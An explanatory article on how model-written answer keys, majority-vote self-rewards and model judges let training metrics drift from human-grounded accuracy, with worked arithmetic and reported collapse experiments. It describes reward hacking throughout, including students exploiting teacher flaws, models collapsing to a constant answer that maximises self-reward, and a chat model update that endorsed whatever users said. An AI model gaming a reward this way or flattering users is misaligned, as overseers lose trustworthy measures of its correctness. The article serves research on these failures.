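# When a model writes its own answer key: how model-scored metrics drift from human-grounded accuracy in self-training and distillation

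## Metrics whose answer key is written by a model

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on labels or rewards derived from its own outputs. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use both because correct answers from people are expensive and, for hard enough questions, may not exist. They still need to tell whether training is working, and the cheapest way is to compare the trained model's answers with answers that a model has already produced. A metric computed this way is model-scored. Its answer key, the set of answers or verdicts against which a program marks the outputs, comes from the trained model itself, its teacher, or a separate model acting as judge.

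When a model writes the answer key, the score measures agreement with that model. Developers usually want to measure human-grounded accuracy, which is correctness according to human judgement or reference answers that people established independently of the model. The two often rise together, but they can diverge because training raises whatever the score measures, including agreement with the key's mistakes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

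### Where the key comes from

The methods below start with questions that have no reference answers. A model answers each question, and a program stores those answers as the key. The student then answers the same questions, and the program scores each answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the student to match the key more often, and the process repeats with the same key or a new one. The methods differ mainly in which model writes the key.

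In classical self-training, the model that writes the answer key is an earlier version of the student. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Self-Training*. A classifier first trains on a small set of examples labelled by people, then labels the items in an unlabelled pool on which its confidence exceeds a threshold. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels, and training treats them as correct. A new classifier trains on both sets, and the cycle repeats until the pool is empty or no remaining item exceeds the threshold. Each new classifier minimises its average error on the human labels plus a weighted average error on the pseudo-labels, so part of its objective is agreement with a model's answer key. The threshold is hard to choose. If the first classifier labelled the whole pool at once, the second would perform just like the first, but a very high threshold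 relies heavily on a confidence measure that the small labelled set may have biased.

A common choice for language models is the majority-vote reward. The model samples several answers to a question (16 in the version that *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests), the most frequent answer becomes the key, and each sample that matches it earns 1. If nine of the 16 samples give 12 and seven give 15, the nine earn the reward whether or not 12 is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying assumption that answers on which samples agree are more likely to be correct. This is often true, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness. The key also changes during training, because each update alters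 the model that produces the next vote. Some methods reward the model's confidence directly instead of using a vote, but the score still comes from the model being trained. The independent alternative is a gold label, a reference answer from outside the training loop, and the reward computed from it is the gold reward.

In distillation, the teacher writes the answer key. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard form for classifiers, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the labels, sometimes with the true labels mixed in. For language models, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews a form in which the teacher gives guidance on text that the student wrote. As *A Brief Overview* (2026), an introduction to these methods, describes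 it, the student writes a response, a frozen teacher assigns probabilities to the possible tokens (word fragments) at every position, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The simplest score for a distilled student is its agreement rate, the share of items on which its top answer matches the teacher's. This rate is sometimes called accuracy. In *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, the student's "training accuracy" is its agreement with the teacher's pseudo-labels. The paper treats a lower value as a good sign because it means the student is not settling early on the teacher's mistakes.

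A model judge reads each answer and returns a verdict without using a stored answer key. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that replacing human annotators with AI judges changes the training target from a compressed version of human values to one model's approximation of them, including that model's blind spots. The evaluation is circular if the judging model, or a closely related model, is also part of the system being judged. For example, a search engine might rank documents with the same model that later grades the ranking.

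### The gap in a worked example

Take 1,000 yes/no items and a model-written key that is right on 850 of them. The table follows one student through training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements where the key is right (of 850) | 750 | 780 |
| Agreements where the key is wrong (of 150) | 50 | 140 |
| Model-scored metric | 80% | 92% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 79% |
| Gap | −5 points | +13 points |

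The metric counts agreements with the key, which rose from 800 before training to 920 after. Each item has only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong key is right. Before training, the student gave 850 correct answers, 750 by agreeing with a correct key and 100 by disagreeing with a wrong one. After training it gave 790, made up of 780 and 10. Its true accuracy fell by six percentage points, while its score on the metric rose by twelve.

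The gap is the model-scored metric minus human-grounded accuracy on the same outputs. Divergence is growth of the gap while training optimises the metric, here 18 points. (Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" with the opposite sign, as the true objective minus the proxy.)

Suppose each item has two possible answers. Let *a* be the number of agreements where the key is right, *b* the number where it is wrong, *w* the number of wrong entries in the key and *n* the number of items. The metric is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and accuracy is (*a* + *w* − *b*)/*n*, so the gap, metric minus accuracy, is (2*b* − *w*)/*n*. For a given key, the gap depends only on how many of the key's errors the student reproduces, and with this key it can range from −15 to +15 points. Accuracy improves only if the student gains correct agreements faster than wrong ones, and this student gained 30 correct and 90 wrong. If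 it had gone on to copy the key perfectly, the metric would be 100% and accuracy would be 85%, the same as at the start. With more than two possible answers, the calculation is more complicated because a student can reject a wrong entry in the key and still be wrong.

Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a network with the same architecture, and added synthetic images to the student's training set. Agreement with the teacher rose and test accuracy fell. The student trained on the smaller set had been more accurate than its teacher, and closer imitation brought it down towards the teacher's level. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement rose and accuracy rose slightly too. The effect of closer agreement therefore depends a good deal on whether the teacher's answer key is more accurate than the student. Agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy even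 where distillation helps. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation improved the average performance of small language models by up to 10%, but found no statistically significant correlation in mathematical reasoning between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

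Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down when somebody uses it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, and all four have counterparts in model-written answer keys.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, then choosing the cases with the highest metric also favors errors that happen to be positive, so the goal will predictably fall short of the metric in those cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A developer who scores fifty checkpoints with a noisy answer key and keeps the best one faces this problem even if the key has no systematic flaw. Manheim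 and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also fairly mild, since selecting on the metric in their simple model still improves the goal, though by less than it improves the metric.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before, as when wind speeds exceed a gauge's design tolerance. A judge that is reliable on ordinary essays may be unreliable on essays from a model trained against it for thousands of updates. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades. Majority-vote training is similar, because the update that changes the student model's answers also changes the answer key. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, like the breeders in the possibly apocryphal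 story of colonial India who raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Contest entrants who know which model will judge their work are in a similar position.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the metric is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Long tails, where rare errors are very large, make harm more likely. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, and saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of experiments. The rewards were drawn at random, so the figure does not estimate how often language-model training goes wrong.

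Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, has its own name for the problem: reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a first formal definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

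J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy increases one and decreases the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the owner values these options at 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time then earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 1. The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this result to any set of policies that contains an open region, such as the set of all randomised policies. Over such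 a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

By this standard, every imperfect answer key is hackable, because a student that copies the key scores 100% and outscores one that answers every item correctly. The definition therefore cannot separate useful keys from dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

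Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more practical test that starts from a base policy, such as the model before optimisation. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. The 1,000-item example meets both conditions. Before training, the correlation across items between matching the key and being right is 0.49, and accuracy then falls from 85% to 79%. The correlation after training is still 0.48, so a developer who monitored only that number would see almost no change.

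Divergence is broader than reward hacking in this sense. If the student had finished with 840 correct and 90 wrong agreements, the metric would be 93% and accuracy 90%. The gap would have grown by eight points even though the student had improved. Collapse refers to severe divergence, in which human-grounded accuracy falls sharply while the model-scored metric stays high or rises.

### Fixed errors, overfitting and recursive training

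A key can contain many errors without causing divergence. Suppose training raises the number of correct agreements from 750 to 800 and leaves the number of wrong ones at 50. The metric rises from 80% to 85% and accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, so the gap stays at −5 points. The metric misstates the level of accuracy but measures the improvement correctly, which is often all a developer needs.

Overfitting is easier to confuse with divergence, since in both cases a rising score hides a problem. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training language models, Lambert distinguishes overfitting, which shows up as a difference between two splits of data on the same task, from over-optimisation, in which the score does improve, even on validation data, but the metric is at fault. If the key's 150 errors follow a pattern,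 for example because the model that wrote it always misreads double negatives, a student that has learned the pattern will also misread them in 1,000 fresh items. The held-out score will again be about 92% if the same model writes the key for those items. If the errors were scattered at random, the student could match them only by memorising, and the held-out score would drop. A held-out set whose key comes from the same model can therefore reveal memorised errors, but not errors that generalise.

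This problem appeared in image classifiers before it appeared in language models. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which makes it more confident in its errors and harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they trained a network with 4,000 human labels and let it label the rest. Naive pseudo-labelling gave high training accuracy but an error of 11.4% on validation images. The problem was visible because the validation labels did not come from the network. Training on blends of two images and their labels cut the error to 7.16%.

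A model can also get worse when there is no score to optimise. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for three rounds, each on a billion tokens of its own generated text per round. Average scores on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger, depending on how much real text was used as a prompt. In a control with the same settings, the models scored 60.6 and 65.3 after one round on a billion tokens of real text, against 59.7 and 64.5 after one round on their own text, which suggests that the generated text caused the decline. Researchers call this decline model collapse. It differs from the collapse of a run trained on its own rewards, because the models were not rewarded for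 agreeing with an answer key and so there was no metric that rose while accuracy fell.

### What counts as human-grounded

Human-grounded accuracy requires people to mark the outputs or to set the reference answers without the model's help. Neither a stronger model's answers nor the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences qualify, because both come from a model. Even direct human approval may not measure accuracy if nobody asks whether the answers are correct. Lambert describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison tests, but it endorsed nearly anything a user told it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

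Marking by people is slow, so many experiments use mathematics problems with known answers as a substitute. Researchers withhold the answers from training and have a program compare them with the model's final answers at every checkpoint. This measures the gap between the model-scored metric and true accuracy over the whole run with almost no extra effort. The method is narrow because it ignores the reasoning behind final answers, and Wang and colleagues warn that an invented derivation can earn the same reward as a sound one. It also covers only mathematics, which suits majority voting unusually well. Many other tasks, as He and colleagues note, have no clear rule for deciding when two answers agree.

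Training runs on such problems can show when accuracy starts to fall. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* most of the models eventually failed under self-generated rewards, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) attributes such failure to a reward that favours consistency over correctness. Researchers use mathematical analysis and measurements of gradients (the directions in which training moves a model's parameters) to study why this happens and why the damage is sometimes smaller than the key's errors would suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) takes up the second question. In some distillation experiments, another model's judgments serve as the ground truth. Marking then costs nothing and researchers can vary one condition at a time, but the ground truth is simulated. They have used this method to study "teacher hacking", in which a student exploits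 its teacher's flaws. Human ratings of essays and translations come closest to what developers care about, but there are fewer items and the marks are noisier. In public search evaluations, both people and models judge many independently built systems. This can expose circular evaluation in use, but the systems differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Developers can estimate the gap between model and human scores in their own pipeline by having people mark a sample of its outputs, called a human-labelled subset.

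## Training runs scored against withheld reference answers

Researchers usually train a model on its own majority-vote reward and score its checkpoints against the withheld reference answers. Most also train a second copy on the same problems with gold rewards. Without this control, they couldn't tell whether a fall in accuracy came from the model's answer key or from something unrelated, such as too high a learning rate.

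Under a majority-vote reward, the gap between average reward and accuracy is never negative. On a problem where the majority is right, a sample earns the reward exactly when it is correct, so the two scores are equal. Where the majority is wrong, the average reward is the share of samples that gave the majority answer, which is at least as large as the share that gave the right one. The whole gap therefore comes from problems where the majority is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and, of 32 samples, 20 answer 12, nine answer 15 and three answer something else. The average reward is 62.5% and accuracy is 28.1%, a gap of 34.4 points. If training makes all 32 samples answer 12, the reward rises to 100% and accuracy falls to zero. Once a model's samples all agree on every problem, the gap equals the share of problems it gets wrong.

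### One training step

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* sets out the procedure under the name self-rewarded training. At each step the program draws 16 problems, and the current model writes 32 solutions to each. The program ignores solutions with no readable final answer and takes the majority vote among the rest to assign the rewards. (If none of the 32 has a readable answer, it drops the problem.)

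The program then compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31 solutions to the same problem. It makes the solution more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the example above, each of the 20 solutions ending in 12 gets 1 − 19/31, or about +0.39. Each of the other 12, including the nine correct solutions, gets 0 − 20/31, or about −0.65, and becomes less likely. With gold rewards, the nine correct solutions would each get 1 − 8/31, or about +0.74, and the remaining 23 would each get about −0.29. A small penalty limits how far the model moves from its original state.

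When all 32 solutions agree, every difference is zero and the problem contributes only the penalty to the update, whether the agreed answer is right or wrong. A unanimous error therefore persists unless training on other problems happens to change the answer.

### From early gains to a constant answer

The paper's main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics. Separate runs trained it on three sets of competition problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection taken mostly from a competition-training website. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and from an easier contest, the AMC. The model answered each test problem 32 times, and its score was the average share of correct answers.

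Early in training, the self-trained model did about as well as the one trained on gold rewards. Its best test accuracy matched the gold run's on the MATH and AIME sets and was about double the original model's on all three sets. Better mathematics may not explain all of that gain, because the original model sometimes ran out of its token budget before giving an answer, and learning to finish in time would raise both accuracy and agreement.

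On DAPO, test accuracy at first rose as fast as in the gold run. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the gold run's final level, and then fell, while the gold run kept improving. At 16 problems a step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or little more than half of the collection. The decline therefore began before the model had gone through the problems once, so memorising repeated items can't have caused it.

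The average self-reward and the measured distance between the trained model and the original both jumped just as test accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the model gave 1 as the final answer to every problem, surrounded by unrelated fragments of text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. The reward was measured on training problems and accuracy on test problems, so the difference between the two curves is not strictly the gap. This hardly matters here, because 1 is wrong for nearly every problem in either set.

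The paper points out that a constant answer is optimal under this reward. All 32 samples agree on every question, so the reward is at its maximum. A different unanimous answer to each question would score just as well, but a single answer is simpler to learn because the model doesn't have to connect each question with its own answer.

Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on the AIME set. The paper conjectures that collapse comes sooner on harder problems, because becoming consistent is easier there than finding solutions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports part of this conjecture. Across its benchmarks, the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with difficulty. Still, DAPO and MATH differ in more than difficulty,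 so comparing them can't settle whether difficulty is the cause.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes another model that gave a constant answer, a Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the maximum speed of a wheel under friction, after correctly working out the driving torque divided by the friction coefficient. Both solutions earned the full reward of 1 because all the other samples also ended in 0. This model could still solve at least these two questions, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model had stopped producing coherent text by the time it collapsed. A program that marks only final answers would score both models at zero despite this difference.

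Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, counted the distinct final answers in each training batch. When accuracy collapsed under voting-based rewards, the count dropped quickly, and the model ended up giving the same answer throughout whole batches and from one batch to the next. They attribute the failure to a shortcut. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, an update can raise it by making frequent answer tokens more likely without changing the reasoning before them. The sucrose example fits this explanation well.

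A results table may not show that a method collapsed late in training. For such methods, Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on a labelled validation set. At those checkpoints, majority voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge from 29.5% to 41.4%, compared with 43.9% for gold rewards. Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 24.0% to 32.6% with majority voting and to 35.6% with gold rewards, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 28.0% to 30.9% and 31.5% respectively. Majority voting thus achieved roughly 75% to 83% of the gain from gold rewards. A developer could get these results only by knowing when to stop training, which Ye and colleagues determined from the validation labels.

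### Five self-derived rewards

A single collapse might come from poor settings. He et al. tested this possibility at length with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on the DAPO problems. They tracked the majority-vote reward, accuracy on three test sets, and what they call reward accuracy, the share of training samples for which the majority-vote reward equals the gold reward. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or beat the gold run on all three test sets. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

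They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of samples per problem. Batch size and sample count mattered a good deal, but training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A long run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The 7-billion-parameter model reached its constant answer at a similar step count, 1,200, but its run used only 16 problems a step, so it had seen about 19,000 problems, little more than one pass. Step counts from different papers are therefore a poor guide to how long a run can safely last.

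The tuning covered five rewards. One was majority vote, and the other four score the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, on the assumption that a confident model is more likely to be right. All five runs declined, but in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How the run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
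| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens written | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The formulas explain the short and repetitive answers. Multiplying probabilities penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model can raise its score by writing less, even if its reasoning gets worse. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the length penalty, but repetitive text is highly predictable, so the model can improve the average by padding its answer with repetition. He and colleagues suggest that dividing out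 the length would probably fix the probability reward, although the two entropy rewards already average over length and still failed.

Majority vote and self-certainty held up best, and neither collapsed within one pass through the problems. He et al. attribute majority voting's resilience to the fact that it compares whole answers, which leaves no token-level quirks to exploit. Majority voting's failure is the least visible of the five. A developer who reads a few outputs will notice one-line answers or looping text, but a model that gradually becomes more confident in wrong answers looks normal until someone grades its answers.

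### Training on one problem at a time

The early gains could mean that self-training corrects errors, or only that it makes the model give its usual answers more consistently. To distinguish these explanations, He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem alone, for 100 rounds of eight samples. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, not majority vote. After each round, they checked whether the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable token, was correct.

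In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer ended as it began, right or wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, it changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. It usually was in the two runs that improved, even though their greedy answers started out wrong. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and incorrect.

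With 25 problems, the true share of changes could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, so the result is better evidence for "mostly amplification" than for any particular rate. A run on one problem also can't show the constant-answer failure, because there is only one question to answer.

The effects of training do spread from one problem to another, however. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and tested it each time on two unseen problems. On both, the greedy answer went from wrong to right, while the model became more confident in its errors on the training problem. The test problems were the two that had improved in the earlier runs, so the model was already close to solving them. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers can improve answers to other problems, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

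### Agreement and accuracy over a run

Accuracy can also level off, rather than collapse, as agreement rises. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, measured the majority ratio, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, while training Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems. The ratio rose much faster under majority-vote rewards than under gold rewards and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off shortly afterwards, at about step 125. This is expected from the update rule, since a problem no longer changes the model once all its sampled answers agree.

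These were test-time training runs, in which a model trains on the test problems without their answers. Yang and colleagues compared each of five models before training, after majority-vote training and after training with gold rewards. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, the AMC and a 500-problem sample of MATH.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Gold rewards | Share of the gold gain |
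|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 97% |

Scores in the gold column may partly reflect memorisation, because those runs trained the model on the answers to the test problems. Qwen2.5-7B went from 7.5% to 62.7% on AIME 2024 with gold rewards, against 22.1% with majority voting, and it is hard to know how much of the 62.7% would hold on new problems. Scores in the "before" column may understate what the models could already do. Qwen3-8B started at 1.5% on AIME 2024 and reached 33% with no outside answers, which suggests that its starting score reflected the form of its answers more than its mathematics.

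Accuracy plateaus at a useful level only if enough of the majority answers are right at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during training on the 2025 AIME problems, which are far too hard for it. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. As training went on, the share of samples that gave the majority answer climbed towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Before training, a few samples had still reached the right answer, but training on wrong majority answers eliminated them.

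Most papers plot reward and accuracy as separate curves, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured the gap between them for Qwen3-4B-Base over 20 steps. The gap grew from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run and stayed at 9 to 10 points in a gold-reward run on identical prompts. It widened while training still appeared to be working. Accuracy on the training problems was indistinguishable between the two runs for the first 15 steps, and both models improved on held-out problems. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the majority of 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after gold-reward training. The run was short, though, and the randomness of the model's output rose sharply in the last few steps, which the paper does not analyse.

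The gap can grow even if the majority answers stay the same, because more samples can come to match the wrong ones. It grows faster if the majority answers become less accurate. *Co-rewarding* (2025) measured their accuracy while three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained on MATH. Under plain majority voting, that accuracy fell sharply for all three. As the majority answers get worse, the next update rewards more wrong answers, which further lowers the majority's accuracy.

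Some systems generate their own questions as well as their own answers, which can make the answer key less reliable. In R-Zero, a 2025 system that He and colleagues describe, one model proposes problems and another solves them, and the solver's majority answer serves as the key. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, a rule meant to keep the problems challenging. This rule also steers training towards problems on which the solver's samples disagree, where a majority vote is least dependable. As the solver improves, the proposer must find harder problems to keep it at 50%, so the key does not necessarily become more accurate.

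Deterioration is not inevitable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts from a small labelled set and adds pseudo-labelled problems in three rounds. The quality of the pseudo-labels improved steadily even as the problems became harder. The method has two advantages over plain majority-vote training, since its first model learns from real answers and it accepts only some of its pseudo-labels, favouring those with low uncertainty. Early stopping, small training sets and outside checks can also limit the damage.

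### Other models and subjects

Most of these results come from Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the runs has 14 billion. Qwen models may be a special case because, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* acknowledges, they improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. If random rewards can raise a model's score, a rise under majority voting is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes. He et al. cite one explanation, that early gains come from learning the expected output format, which would apply to almost any reward.

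How long a run lasts before collapse varies widely between models. He et al. trained four models on DAPO with majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a reward accuracy close to zero by step 200, meaning that almost every sample earned a reward for a wrong answer. A version of the Llama model with further training on worked examples improved before it collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model trained on a much stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Training before the run made a large difference within each family, so model family alone is unlikely to explain the variation.

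He and colleagues used this variation as a diagnostic. They define the model collapse step as the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed at steps ranging from 14 to 195, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with gold rewards. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full gold-reward training would need. They also present the test as needing no reference answers, which is puzzling because reward accuracy is defined by comparison with the gold reward. A developer without labels would have to infer collapse from another signal, such as a sudden jump in agreement.

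*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* likewise found that results depended on earlier training. Only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority voting, on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward increased. The experimenters had first removed every problem that a model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, which requires the reference answers. A developer with unlabelled problems could not do this, and would also train on problems the model never solves, where the majority answer is bound to be wrong.

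The range of subjects is also narrow, mostly competition mathematics. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lists a 2026 study of code reasoning by Jin and colleagues among the cases where training without labels collapsed, so the failure also occurs outside mathematics. But code, like mathematics, is easy to check.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) gives some idea of how majority voting might perform on video. It trains models to answer questions about events in scenes that a program generates, so the program can compute the right answers. The developers did not train on majority votes, but they worked out the majority answer for 7,420 groups of sampled answers and found that it was wrong in 52.5% of them. The figure was 56.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 48.2% for one with 8 billion.

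## Mathematical explanations and gradient measurements

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the early gains and later failures of majority-vote training. One is based on where repeated votes lead for a single question. The other is based on the update that a whole batch of questions produces, and whether errors in the answer key add up or cancel in it. The two explanations differ on whether training can correct a wrong majority answer.

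### One question in isolation

He and colleagues start from a standard reinforcement learning objective, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a large β keeps updates small.

Suppose the majority answer to a question has probability *p*, and an update changes this to *x*. Only the majority answer earns a reward, so the expected reward is *x* and the objective is

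*x* − β [*x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x*/(1 − *x*) = e^(1/β) · *p*/(1 − *p*).

A full update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Solved for *x*, this is

*x* = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. The formula contains no term for whether the majority answer is right.

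In an example with ten questions and β = 1, the majority answer is right on six questions and has probability 0.6 on each. On the other four, the majority answer is wrong and has probability 0.4, while the correct answer has probability 0.3.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, six questions where it is right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1 |
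| Majority answer, four questions where it is wrong | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Correct answer on those four | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Average majority-vote score | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Gap | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Accuracy improves because the six questions gain more than the four lose. The gap grows from the first update, so in this example divergence starts while accuracy is still improving.

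He and colleagues prove that repeated updates take the majority answer's probability to 1. Once the probability is close to 1, each full update divides the remaining distance by about e^(1/β), or 2.7 in the example. A real training step moves only part of the way to the optimum, which slows convergence but does not change the end point. The final model always gives the initial majority answer, and it uses the different reasoning paths to that answer in the same proportions as before.

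The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and, in the main text, that every update raises *p*. The second assumption doesn't guarantee that *p* approaches 1, since *p* can keep rising and still level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

The derivation also measures the penalty relative to the current model, which changes with each update. If the penalty were measured relative to the original model, the example would stop changing after one update, with a score of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.55. This matters little in practice because β is usually small. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used β = 0.001, which makes the multiplier e^1000, so a single update to the optimum already puts nearly all the probability on the majority answer.

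To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH problems, one at a time, for 50 steps with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%.

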